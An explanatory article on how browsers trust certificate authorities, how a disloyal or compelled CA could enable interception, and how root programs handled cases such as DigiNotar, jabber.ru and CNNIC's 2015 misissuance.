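# Certificate authorities tied to surveillance and intelligence interests

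## How certificate authorities are trusted and who decides

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates, small files that each tie a website's name to a cryptographic key. Web browsers come with a list of CAs whose signatures they accept, and they rely on those signatures to tell a real site, such as a bank's, from an impostor. A CA that signed a false certificate could therefore help a spy pose as almost any site on the web. Browser makers removed or turned away three CAs that were under suspicion of this kind: CNNIC, China's internet registry, in 2015; DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates, in 2019; and TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, in 2022. Each time, the browser makers had to judge whose interests the operator would serve if they clashed with those of the people who rely on it. Anyone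 choosing who should hold a powerful signing key faces the same problem, including for keys whose signature would make an AI system treat an instruction as authorised.

### One connection, step by step

When a browser opens an https address, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the private key matching the public key inside. To check that this key belongs to the site and not to an impostor, the browser follows a chain of signatures. The site's certificate is signed with the key of an intermediate certificate, which lets its holder issue further certificates. The intermediate is signed with the key of a root certificate, the CA's top-level certificate. The browser looks for that root in its root store, the list of roots it accepts without further proof. If the root is there and every signature is valid, the browser accepts the site's key as genuine and starts encrypting.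 Otherwise, it shows the user a warning page.

Version 3.1 of Mozilla's Root Store Policy requires CAs included in Firefox to sign customers' certificates with an intermediate rather than directly with a root. A CA can then keep its root key offline and do its daily work with intermediates, which are easier to replace.

According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Chrome also checks the certificate's dates, key size, algorithms and permitted uses, and whether the chain passes through a CA that Google has blocked. Chrome can do these checks by itself, but it cannot determine whether the person who requested the certificate controlled the domain. The CA has to verify that before issuing the certificate, as Google explains, and the browser trusts the result without checking it.

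### Any authority, any domain

This procedure does not tie a domain to a particular CA. Unless someone has restricted a root, it can anchor a certificate for any name on the web, so a bank that buys its certificates from one careful CA is still exposed to mistakes and bad faith by the other CAs in the store.

For example, between February 2024 and August 2025 the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public DNS resolver (a service that turns domain names into network addresses) run by the American company Cloudflare. Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the addresses by mistake. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an attacker would have needed one of the certificates and its private key, victims whose software trusted Fina, and a way to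 intercept their traffic. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android did not, so users of that software with default settings were not at risk. Fina said it had kept the private keys in its own environment and then destroyed them, which Cloudflare could not verify. Cloudflare found no sign of abuse, but conceded that it probably could not detect an attacker on the path between a user and its servers.

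Someone who has everything on Cloudflare's list can carry out what engineers call a man-in-the-middle attack. The interceptor, at a point such as an internet provider or a national gateway, answers the user's browser with the false certificate. The browser accepts the certificate because its signatures lead to a root the browser trusts. The interceptor then decrypts the traffic and passes it to the real site over a second connection, reading or altering passwords and messages on the way. The user sees the usual page without a warning, and the interceptor looks like an ordinary visitor to the site.

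Employers and antivirus products sometimes do much the same thing by adding their own root certificate to a computer, a practice Mozilla has noted with some regret. They need access to the computer first, while a false certificate from a publicly trusted CA works without that access.

### Narrowing the power and watching its use

The most direct restriction is a name constraint, a list of permitted domains that a CA writes into an intermediate certificate. Browsers reject certificates for domains outside the list, so an intermediate limited to one university's domain cannot be used to impersonate a bank. Mozilla encourages CAs to constrain all their intermediates and asks for no audit report on those with name constraints, though it accepts that constraints are not always practical. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) also allows Google to restrict a root to particular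 top-level or second-level domains, whatever the CA's own certificates allow. Google could use this to limit a national CA to sites under its country's top-level domain.

With key pinning, the browser or app stores in advance the keys it expects for a given site and refuses any others, even when a trusted CA has certified them. This protects a browser maker's own domains very well, since the maker knows which keys to expect there. Pinning is riskier for other sites, because a site that loses its pinned keys locks out its visitors.

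Certificate Transparency (CT) makes a CA's use of its power visible without limiting that power. CAs submit the certificates they issue to public, append-only logs, where anyone can look for suspicious ones. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which every node carries a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the nodes below it. Changing an old entry would change the top of the tree, which observers could notice. The log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it receives, and the browser requires such timestamps before it connects. Chrome enforces this for certificates dated after 30 April 2018. Firefox followed on desktop computers only in February 2025, when Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that a site would essentially need two timestamps.

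Logging can expose a false certificate only after it has been issued, and only if somebody reads the logs. Fina logged its certificates for 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare operates a log itself and offers monitoring to its customers, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders, about eighteen months after Fina issued the first. Cloudflare's own alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses.

### The rulebook

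CAs and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Its Baseline Requirements took effect in July 2012, and members amend them by ballot. The rules govern, among other things, how a CA checks that an applicant controls a domain. Since March 2025, CAs have had to corroborate the results from several points on the network, which makes the check harder to pass for an attacker who has hijacked a single route. The rules also limit the life of a certificate to 200 days at present, falling to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* describes the rules as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for issuing publicly trusted certificates and states that they bind no CA until browser makers adopt and enforce them.

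Each CA must also publish a certification practice statement describing how it checks applicants and how it issues and revokes certificates. Several browser makers keep their records on CAs in a shared register, the Common CA Database. Its policy, CCADB (2026), requires each CA to follow its published statement strictly. This requirement achieves little if the statement is vague. From July 2027, Mozilla will no longer accept words such as "promptly" or "periodically" where the CA could reasonably give a figure.

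An outside auditor then checks the CA at least once a year against the criteria of either WebTrust, a scheme from the North American accounting profession, or ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Mozilla wants these audits to run without a gap from the day the CA generates its key until the day Mozilla stops trusting it. For audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will also require a more detailed report on which controls the auditor tested, how, and with what results. The CA need not publish that report but must hand it over within 30 days if Mozilla asks. Under the CCADB policy, an auditor's reservations are not generally a reason by themselves to remove a CA.

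### Withdrawing trust

A browser maker that loses confidence in a CA can choose how much trust to withdraw. It can block a single intermediate certificate, which disables every certificate issued under it but leaves the CA's other certificates working. Usually the CA revokes the intermediate and browser makers send the revocation to their users' browsers. Mozilla does this through a list called OneCRL, described in its *CA/Additional Trust Changes*. Chrome uses Google's equivalent, CRLSet, to block all revoked CA certificates that it would otherwise trust. Revocation used to be much less reliable for individual websites' certificates because there are so many of them. With the system described in Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Firefox on desktop computers now downloads a compressed list of all the revoked certificates in the CT logs and updates it every twelve hours. These channels can be fast.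 In the Fina affair, about nine hours after the first notice, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates.

A distrust-after date cuts off a CA's future business without breaking its existing customers' sites. The browser rejects certificates issued after the date but still accepts older ones. To determine when a certificate was issued, Mozilla uses its Valid-From date, while Google uses the earliest timestamp from a CT log. The difference matters when the CA is suspected of dishonesty, because the CA writes the Valid-From date itself and could backdate it, whereas the log signs the timestamp.

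Google used this method in 2025 against two CAs, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, because its confidence in them had fallen, as it explained in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. It set the cut-off at the end of 31 July 2025, according to its *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, and left certificates with earlier timestamps alone. A distrust-after date therefore does nothing about a false certificate that a CA has already issued and logged. Someone has to find and revoke that certificate separately or wait for it to expire, though the wait is less dangerous now that certificate lifetimes are shorter.

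Removing a root ends trust in all the certificates that depend on it at once. In Chrome, the change typically reaches users within a day of its release, and visitors to any site that still depends on the root then see a warning. Large or official CAs are therefore harder to drop than small ones. In *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, Mozilla considered delaying the end of its trust in a Chunghwa root for websites because Taiwan's digital ministry was still moving government sites to some 12,000 new certificates.

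Removal does not necessarily imply misconduct, either. Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than fifteen years old, and it sets trust for websites and email separately. In one batch of 33 changes in spring 2026, Mozilla (2026) counted 13 outright removals, 11 roots losing website trust, 8 losing email trust, and one distrust-after date.

### Root programs and their discretion

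The teams that make these decisions, and the rules they follow, are called root programs. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Cisco each run one. In a joint statement, Linux Foundation's *The View from Here* (2025), they stress that each sets its own policy and reaches its own conclusions, which is how Fina could be in Microsoft's store but not in Mozilla's. Some stores are used far beyond one product; many Linux distributions, for example, copy Mozilla's. Chrome relied on the operating system's store until Google began rolling out its own in 2022, and Apple's policies still prevent Chrome from using that store on iPhones.

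One reason Mozilla gives for keeping its own root store is that companies that make operating systems often have governments as customers, and so sometimes make root store decisions that Mozilla would not consider to be in the interest of individuals. People who worry about whom a CA serves can reasonably ask the same about a root program.

A CA that wants to join a root program files its application in the Common CA Database, the public has six weeks to comment, and each program then decides separately. At Mozilla, the appointed owner of the CA certificate module and a group of peers decide, and a CA that objects can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leadership. Admission applies to the operator that went through this process. Mozilla and Google both warn CAs not to assume that trust is transferable, and both require advance notice of a change of ownership. Google requires at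 least 30 days' notice where the law permits.

Meeting all the written requirements does not entitle a CA to inclusion in Mozilla's root store. Under section 7.1 of its policy, Mozilla decides on inclusion according to the risks "to typical users of our products". It promises a public process but reserves the right to refuse a CA without having to explain why. Its one example of an undue risk is a CA that knowingly issues certificates without the knowledge of the organisations named in them, the kind needed for interception. Under section 7.3, Mozilla may disable or remove a certificate at its sole discretion, "at any time and for any reason", though it promises to publicise the decision when the reason is a breach of the policy.

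Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires roots to give Chrome's users value "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". In *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), Google requires applicants to show clearly that they meet this standard and, like Mozilla, says it has no duty to justify its decision.

Neither company has committed to waiting for proof of wrongdoing before it stops trusting a CA. Under Google's test, the amount of suspicion needed to remove a CA depends on how useful the CA is. Even a modest risk can be enough to remove one that serves few sites, while one that secures a country's public services can be kept despite considerable doubt. CAs that are removed may consider this arbitrary, and it is fair to question whether browser makers apply their discretion evenly. The argument for this discretion is that users cannot vet CAs themselves, and that a program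 that waited for a proven interception might never act, because users and sites see little sign of one. In their joint statement, the root programs call public trust a privilege that a CA has to keep earning.

A root program's discretion matters most for risks its rules don't cover. An auditor examines whether a CA guards its keys, verifies domains and follows its practice statement, and the CCADB policy limits the published report to the CA's conformity with the stated criteria. A CA owned by an intelligence contractor could honestly pass such audits every year until its owner asked for a false certificate. To act before then, a root program needs another way to determine whose interests the CA serves, because auditors don't examine this.

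## The theory: when a state or spy agency would use a certificate authority

*Certified Lies* (Soghoian and Stamm, 2010) explains when a government would want a false certificate and whom it would ask for one. Christopher Soghoian was then a doctoral student at Indiana University and Sid Stamm worked at Mozilla, though both wrote in a personal capacity. They described what they called the compelled certificate creation attack, in which a government agency uses a court order or other legal process to make a CA in its own country issue a false certificate, then uses it to intercept traffic.

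A CA can easily issue a false certificate because it already has the equipment and only needs to skip the identity check. The agency can demand one certificate for each website it wants to impersonate. Soghoian and Stamm thought the agency would more likely demand an intermediate certificate, which would let it issue as many false certificates as it liked without the CA's knowledge.

### Why a government would press a company

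Some governments run their own CAs, and in 2009 Microsoft's root store included those of more than twenty. Soghoian and Stamm gave two reasons why a government would still turn to a company. First, many governments, including those of Britain and Israel, had no CA that the major browsers trusted. Second, a certificate carries its issuer's signature, so anyone who found a false one from a state CA could prove where it came from. A company's signature incriminates the government less, because the company might have made a mistake or been hacked.

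The argument assumes that a CA cannot refuse a lawful order. Soghoian and Stamm conceded that such an order might not be lawful in the United States, since it would force the CA to lie about someone's identity. One CA told them it had planned for court orders and had a "kill switch" for wiping its data centre and moving elsewhere. Mozilla has recorded a milder suggestion, that CAs state which country's law they answer to and promise to verify that a government order is lawful before complying. That promise would not prevent the attack in *Certified Lies*, which begins with a lawful order.

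Soghoian and Stamm then considered some hypothetical cases. An American agency that wants an American suspect's Citibank records has little use for a false certificate, because it can order the bank to hand them over. Finnish authorities who want to read a visiting American's Gmail have no power over Google, but they can access the hotel's internet connection and pressure a Finnish CA. American authorities who want the Chinese bank records of an executive visiting the United States may not want to alert China by asking for them. The attack is therefore most useful to a government that can access the user's connection and use a CA, but can't get the data from the website or doesn't want to ask.

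Blaze came to a similar view in *The Spy in the Middle* on the day the draft appeared. He pointed out that wiretappers want to go unnoticed, and a false certificate always carries some risk that the target will see it. The police can usually just ask a shop or hotel for its records. He concluded that intelligence agencies were the more likely customers for this kind of interception.

### The Packet Forensics device

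A surveillance industry conference prompted the paper. One of the two authors attended the invitation-only event in Washington in October 2009, where an Arizona company called Packet Forensics was selling a device of about four square inches that could sit unnoticed in a network and intercept encrypted web, email and voice traffic. According to the brochure, government users could import a copy of any legitimate key they obtained, "potentially by court order", or generate "look-alike" keys to give the target a false sense of security. The company described the devices as cheap enough to be disposable. The US government had authorised their export in July 2009. In 2022, researchers traced links between Packet Forensics and TrustCor.

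When a Wired journalist called in March 2010, the company's spokesman, Ray Saulino, denied that the product worked as advertised or that anyone used it. The next day, according to Soghoian and Stamm, he told Wired that the technology was nothing special and that its intended customers were in law enforcement.

The brochure is good evidence that somebody expected to sell interception equipment to governments, but much weaker evidence that any CA had cooperated. A "legitimate key" obtained by court order could be the website's own key, in which case no CA would have to issue a false certificate. A look-alike key without a trusted CA's signature would trigger a browser warning. In the abstract of its March 2010 draft, *Certified Lies* cited "alarming evidence" suggesting that the attack was in active use. The abstract of the later version says there was no direct evidence of this, which is the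 better reading of the brochure, although the introduction still describes active use as likely.

### Willing, compelled and honest CAs

A government doesn't need a court order if the CA is willing. The CA's owner may share the agency's aims, or may want money or contracts. Blaze had remarked a decade earlier that commercial CAs protect people from anyone whose money the CAs won't take. A willing CA can also help a foreign government that has no power to compel it.

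An intruder can issue false certificates even from an honest CA, as happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module, and someone had to activate them with a smartcard before they could be used. But some keys were evidently active at the time, so the intruder could sign with them without stealing them.

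DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed one that covered all of Google's subdomains, and an attacker used it for weeks to intercept traffic before someone posted it publicly on 28 August. Browsers had been checking the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's server, and investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses in those requests, 95% of them in Iran. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. Several traces pointed to a perpetrator in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

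Someone who controls the network can also deceive an honest CA without breaking into it. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) describes how this probably happened to jabber.ru, a Russian chat service hosted in Germany. On 16 October 2023, its administrator got a warning about an expired certificate, although every certificate on the server was current. The expired one belonged to an interceptor in front of the server. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates automatically, had issued it and several others since April without the administrator's knowledge.

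Let's Encrypt checks over the network that an applicant controls the domain, so an interceptor who receives all the server's traffic can answer in the server's place. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) describes how more distant attackers can do the same by diverting the server's traffic. Since 2025, CAs have had to make these checks from several points on the network. This helps against such diversions but does little against an interceptor at the hosting company, because all routes to the server meet there.

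ValdikSS confirmed about 90 days of interception and thought it might have lasted six months. He found no sign of a break-in on the servers. Both hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, appeared to have reconfigured their networks around jabber.ru, and he concluded that the German police had probably ordered this. He considered an intrusion into both companies possible but much less likely. Neither the companies nor the German government had responded to The Record when it published *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*, so the attribution is an inference. The Record also reported that jabber.ru had moved to Germany to escape Russian surveillance.

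In both cases, trusted CAs had genuinely signed the false certificates, so nobody could tell from the certificate alone whether the CA was disloyal, under orders, broken into or tricked. Whoever intercepted jabber.ru controlled the network next to the server and so did not need a CA's cooperation. The attacker in Iran could redirect users there but did not control the network next to Google's servers, and so needed a CA's signing key.

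### The weakest-link sum

Because any trusted CA can vouch for any site, the system has what *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) calls "weakest-link" security. A short calculation shows how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose that there are n CAs and that each turns disloyal with probability p, independently of the others. Each stays loyal with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay loyal with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one turns disloyal is therefore

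1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 100 CAs and a probability of one in a thousand each, the chance of at least one case is about 9.5%. With the 264 root CAs that Soghoian and Stamm counted in Microsoft's store, it is about 23%. If one in a thousand is the risk per year, and the years are independent too, the chance for 100 CAs over ten years is about 63%.

Nobody has measured p, so these figures illustrate the effect of having many CAs and are not estimates. The assumption that CAs turn disloyal independently is also doubtful. Soghoian and Stamm treated all the CAs in one country as equals, because a government that can compel one can compel the others. Suppose the 100 CAs are spread evenly over ten countries, and each government has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning all ten of its CAs at once. Each CA is as risky as before, but the chance that at least one turns disloyal falls from 9.5% to about 1%.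 When that does happen, though, ten CAs turn together. This makes little difference to an ordinary website, since one disloyal CA is enough to impersonate it, but it would matter a great deal to any scheme that relied on several CAs to check one another.

Using the same p for every CA hides how much a single risky CA can add to the total. Suppose 99 of the CAs each carry a risk of 0.1% and the last carries a risk of 5% because of who owns it. The total is then about 14%, and removing that CA brings it down to 9.4%, while removing one of the others would hardly change it. A root program therefore gains most from finding the few CAs that are much riskier than the rest. A spy agency also has reason to look for them, because it can choose which CA to approach and will presumably pick the one most likely to agree.

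### What a CA stands to lose

A CA's owner has reasons to refuse. Let V be what the owner gains from issuing a false certificate, in money or favours. Let d be the chance that somebody discovers the certificate and browser makers remove the CA because of it, and let L be what the owner then loses. Issuing the certificate pays if V is greater than d × L. If the CA's business is worth $50 million and d is 20%, the owner should want more than $10 million for a single false certificate. (The sums of money here are invented, apart from those in the insurance scheme below.)

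The loss to a CA if it is exposed, L, can be the whole company. DigiNotar did not survive, although its failing was poor security, not disloyalty. Large CAs have more to lose but may be less likely to lose it, because they are harder for browser makers to drop. Soghoian and Stamm found browser makers reluctant to drop CAs even for bad practices.

The chance of discovery rises with the number of people the interceptor uses the certificate on. If each target has a 1% chance of exposing it, using it on 300 people carries a risk of about 95%. An agency that wants to keep using its CA will therefore save false certificates for a few valuable targets.

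Discovery also depends on somebody reading the CT logs. The jabber.ru certificates were in the logs for months, and the interception was discovered only because the interceptor let one expire. Most software other than browsers accepts certificates without proof of logging, according to *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, so an attacker targeting that software may be able to avoid the logs altogether.

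Matsumoto and Reischuk's *IKP* proposes an insurance scheme in which a participating CA that issues an unauthorised certificate automatically pays the affected website and whoever reported it. They set the payments so that a CA would expect to lose money on every false certificate, even if it colluded with others. With their sample figures, it would pay $2,990 to the website and $100 to the finder. But their calculations leave out any payment made outside the scheme, and they did not try to defend against states that compel CAs, which they called irrational adversaries with "an effectively unlimited budget". Yet a state that would pay far more than $3,090 to read a foreign minister's email is acting rationally, because it values the certificate more highly than the scheme allows for.

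### Owners with intelligence income

A company that lives by selling certificates would risk nearly everything it has (L) for a single payment (V). An intelligence contractor that owns a small CA on the side has less at stake. If the CA is worth $2 million and d is again 20%, the contractor's expected loss is $400,000. Refusing may also bring a loss, R, so the contractor gains by issuing the certificate if V + R is greater than d × L. If an agency that buys $5 million of services a year hints that it might go elsewhere, R alone is more than enough. For a CA under legal compulsion, R could include fines or prison for its executives. A state that owns a CA can cover the CA's losses, so it mainly risks the embarrassment of exposure.

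There are also reasons not to misuse a CA. Spy agencies dislike publicity, and a contractor that exposed its client's operation might lose the client as well as the CA. V is only the advantage over the next best method, and that advantage is often small. BetaNews' *Has SSL become pointless?* suggested in 2010 that attacking the user's device might be easier than intercepting the connection. A place in the browsers' root stores is hard to replace, so an owner who meant to misuse it would have good reason to wait for an exceptional target.

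Outsiders rarely know any of these quantities for a particular CA. The argument also applies to some degree to every CA, since each answers to some government, so taken alone it would justify removing nearly all of them. It can identify owners who would have less to lose by cheating, but that is not evidence that they intend to cheat.

A clean record doesn't settle whether a CA is loyal, because a patient but disloyal owner would have one too. Suppose a root program puts the chance that a CA is disloyal at 5%, and a disloyal owner would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a visible false certificate. If an honest CA would certainly have a clean record, ten clean years should lower the program's estimate only to about 4.5%.

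## Misissued certificates as evidence: CNNIC, 2015

In January 2010, Chinese internet users began asking Mozilla to remove a recently added CA, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), from its root store, although CNNIC was not known to have issued a false certificate. *Mozilla and CNNIC* (Edge, 2010) reports that CNNIC applied to join in February 2009. Mozilla opened a public discussion on 13 October and closed it nine days later, after CNNIC had fixed some technical problems. The protest started on 27 January, about six weeks after Mozilla had finished adding the root, and soon drew about 60 comments on the original application and more than 100 messages on a mailing list.

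The protesters accused CNNIC of spreading malware that the government used to spy on its citizens, and of helping with the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking websites. They also disputed a statement by CNNIC's representative, Liu Yan, that it was "not a Chinese Government organization". State ties did not disqualify a CA at Mozilla, whose root store already included government CAs from Japan and Taiwan. Edge doubted that spreading malware would disqualify CNNIC either, if it had kept that activity separate from its work as a CA. He pointed out that the American company Verisign had once redirected domain-name queries in breach of internet standards, but nobody had asked browser makers to drop its roots.

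Johnathan Nightingale, replying for Mozilla, asked for "specific, concrete evidence" that CNNIC had broken the root policy. He thought the best evidence would be a certificate signed by CNNIC that impersonated a site known to use another CA. He saw no point in asking CNNIC for assurances, since the alleged government pressure would override them.

Edge's readers argued about whether such a certificate would ever be discovered. One expected that somebody who had deleted CNNIC's root by hand would eventually get a warning on a site like Gmail, see CNNIC's name on the certificate and report it. Another replied that CNNIC could send false certificates only to the network addresses of a few dissidents and would probably never get caught.

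### A test certificate in Egypt

In early 2015, Mideast Communication Systems (MCS), a Cairo company that worked with network security products, approached CNNIC because it wanted to issue certificates itself. According to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC*, CNNIC gave MCS an intermediate certificate for testing. The intermediate had no name constraints, so whoever held its key could issue certificates for any website. CNNIC relied on a contract in which MCS promised to issue certificates only for its own domains.

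MCS said that CNNIC had given it no guidance on protecting the key. It put the key on what it considered its most secure system, a firewall that could intercept encrypted traffic. When a computer behind the firewall opened an https site, the firewall made a certificate for that site and signed it with the key. Almost every browser in the world accepted certificates signed with this key, unlike those from firewalls that use an employer's own root certificate.

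According to MCS's report to CNNIC, an engineer then used Chrome to browse the web on a test lab computer over the weekend, which in Egypt is Friday and Saturday. Chrome pinned the keys of Google's own sites, and the firewall's keys did not match. MCS said that Chrome had reported the mismatch to Google. CNNIC quoted the report on Mozilla's mailing list, where Barnes (2015), in *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC*, had asked the public what Mozilla should do.

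*Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) dates the discovery to Friday 20 March, one day after the intermediate became valid. Google alerted CNNIC and the other browser makers and blocked the intermediate in Chrome. CNNIC revoked it and explained itself to Google on 22 March.

Mozilla's accounts differ on how long the intermediate certificate was meant to last. Mozilla (2015) first gave two weeks, then 23 days in its later analysis. Gervase Markham of Mozilla copied the dates from the certificate itself, and they run from 19 March to 3 April, which is 15 days.

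Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015) treated the quick discovery as a sign that the CA system corrects its errors well, but the discovery also depended a good deal on luck. Langley thought the firewall had probably made false certificates for other sites too, and only the Google ones led to its discovery. If the engineer had not visited Google's sites, or had used a browser without pinning, the intermediate might well have expired before anyone outside MCS noticed.

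### What CNNIC had promised

CNNIC's practice statement contained no procedure for issuing intermediates to outsiders. It said the certificates CNNIC issued would be ordinary ones, which cannot sign other certificates. It also said that CNNIC did not entrust the keys of its roots and intermediates to another agency, though Mozilla conceded that this might refer only to the keys listed in the statement. An Yin, CNNIC's product manager, admitted in Barnes's discussion that the statement did not cover external intermediates and said this was the first CNNIC had issued.

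Mozilla's policy and the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements required a CA that issued an intermediate certificate to an outsider either to constrain it or to disclose it and have it audited. CNNIC did neither. Markham gathered from An Yin's answers that CNNIC's system could not yet produce name constraints. Before issuing an unconstrained intermediate, CNNIC should have made sure that MCS had its own practice statement, had generated the key by an approved procedure in a secure place, and had passed an auditor's readiness assessment. MCS had done none of this. CNNIC argued that a contract was enough for a test and that it had planned to make the necessary changes by its next audit, in April.

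The rules also required a CA to keep its key in a device certified to level 3 of FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, or an equivalent standard. MCS described its firewall as compliant. Peter Bowen, who took part in the discussion, looked up the certification and found that several parts of the firewall had reached level 3, but the device as a whole had reached only level 2.

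Mozilla then went through CNNIC's replies to the letters it had sent to all CAs over the years:

- In February 2012, Mozilla warned that it might remove the roots of any CA whose intermediates turned up in interception after 27 April. CNNIC replied that it had reviewed its intermediates, that none served this purpose, and that it had never issued one to a third party.
- In January 2013, CNNIC said it had scanned its database and found no current intermediate that browsers should not trust.
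- In July 2013, it acknowledged that knowingly misissuing a certificate could cost it all its places in Mozilla's products.
- In May 2014, it listed three intermediates and said that it operated all of them itself.

If An Yin was right that MCS's intermediate was CNNIC's first external one, all these replies may have been true when CNNIC gave them. But they show that CNNIC knew Mozilla prohibited interception and knew it had to constrain or disclose its intermediates, so it could not plead ignorance. The contract with MCS is also evidence that CNNIC knew this, but it counts somewhat in CNNIC's favour. A CA that wanted its customer to intercept traffic would have had no reason to forbid interception in writing, except as cover.

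### The odds of an audit finding it

The intermediate became valid after CNNIC's 2014 audit and was due to expire on 3 April, so no audit period covered it. Only sampling past certificates could have revealed it. The Baseline Requirements called for a quarterly check of one certificate or 3% of those issued. A simple random sample of 3% would miss any given certificate 97% of the time. According to Bowen, Google's web crawler had found 219 unexpired CNNIC certificates, 3% of which is about seven.

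If a CA issued ten such intermediates, there would still be a 74% chance (0.97^10) that the sample missed them all. The CA would have to issue 23 before the sample was more likely than not to catch at least one.

The false certificates for Google's sites could not have been in the sample, because the firewall had made them and CNNIC had no record of them. Even if the sample had included the intermediate, many auditors might not have objected to an expired certificate, as Mozilla pointed out, and Mozilla would then not have heard of it. An Yin said that CNNIC planned to discuss external intermediates with its auditors in April, so the auditors might have learned of the certificate that way, but that would have depended on CNNIC being honest.

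### Was CNNIC treated like the others?

In the three years before, trusted intermediates from three other CAs had ended up being used for interception. Mozilla compared these cases with CNNIC's.

| CA | What the CA intended | Who received the intermediate | Mozilla's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, American company, February 2012 | To let the customer intercept traffic | A corporation, for its internal network | Blocked two intermediates and warned all CAs; no action against Trustwave |
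| TurkTrust, Turkish company, January 2013 | To issue ordinary certificates; it made two intermediates by mistake | Customers, one of which used its intermediate for interception | Blocked both; put a request for a new root on hold for about five months, pending an extra audit |
| ANSSI, French government CA, December 2013 | To issue an intermediate, but not for interception | Another part of the French government | Blocked the intermediate; restricted ANSSI's roots to .fr and 12 overseas French domains |
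| CNNIC, March 2015 | To issue a test intermediate, but not for interception | MCS, an outside company | Blocked the intermediate; stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates |

Judged by intent alone, Trustwave behaved worst, yet it was punished least. Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, explained in the mailing-list discussion that the rules had caused some confusion at the time and that root programs had accepted Trustwave's reading as a possible one. Mozilla responded to Trustwave in February 2012 by warning all CAs and giving them two months to find and revoke similar intermediates. It is reasonable to punish a CA that ignored this warning more severely than Trustwave, whose conduct prompted it.

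TurkTrust issued intermediate certificates by accident. One of them, in the name of a Turkish government domain, was used to sign a false certificate for Google's sites, according to Trend Micro's *Microsoft Security Advisory* (2015). CNNIC, unlike TurkTrust, meant to issue an intermediate.

ANSSI is the hardest case to distinguish from CNNIC. Its misconduct also came after the warning and involved a firewall and a recipient that broke the rules. Microsoft's *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2013) identifies the recipient as the French Treasury directorate, which had issued itself a further intermediate. Mozilla said the directorate's staff wanted to block websites they considered unsafe. Yet ANSSI could still issue certificates for French sites. Mozilla explained the difference by saying that ANSSI's intermediate had stayed within one organisation, while CNNIC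 had violated its own practice statement by giving unlimited issuing power to an outside company it had not vetted.

Barnes, who worked at Mozilla, at first proposed restricting CNNIC's roots to certain domains, as in the French case. A limit to Chinese domains would have hurt some customers, since more than a quarter of the CNNIC certificates that Markham counted were for .com addresses. A week later, Barnes wanted to remove the roots. He was most troubled that CNNIC had violated its own practice statement. By then An Yin had made the admissions about the statement, and Sleevi had posted a list of the rules CNNIC had broken. This suggests that Mozilla's position hardened because of the documents and not because CNNIC was Chinese.

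Peter Gutmann, a security researcher, did not believe it. He argued that other CAs had done worse things, such as selling certificates to criminals, and that browser makers seemed to have an informal rule against CAs that were "Chinese or Arab/Persian/Turkic". Markham was disappointed that Gutmann had made such a serious accusation without careful analysis, and noted that the earlier offenders included an American and a French CA. Matt Palmer, who wanted CNNIC removed, said he would have argued for removal in the other cases too if he had been there.

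The dispute also reached the CA/Browser Forum. Wang (2015), the head of the Chinese CA WoSign, complained in a message titled *FW* that TurkTrust and the Western company Comodo had also issued false Google certificates and kept their roots. Sleevi replied that nationality played no part in such decisions and referred Wang to Mozilla's analysis, which Wang then called clear.

Mozilla gave specific reasons that fit the documents. But there are only four cases, all different, so nobody can tell whether a Western CA with CNNIC's faults would have received the same penalty. CNNIC had few customers outside China, which probably made it easier for browser makers to drop it without much disruption to most of their users.

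### How the browser makers responded

After investigating the incident with CNNIC, Google announced on 1 April 2015 that its products would no longer recognise CNNIC's two roots. Chrome would still accept existing certificates from a published list for a limited time. CNNIC could reapply once it had suitable controls and submitted all its certificates to CT logs.

A day later, Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* announced that Firefox would reject any CNNIC certificate dated 1 April or later. To guard against backdating, which Sleevi had warned about, Mozilla asked CNNIC for a list of its current certificates and threatened further action if others turned up. Mozilla later built a list of the older certificates into its software. Barnes had proposed removing the roots altogether if CNNIC reapplied and failed.

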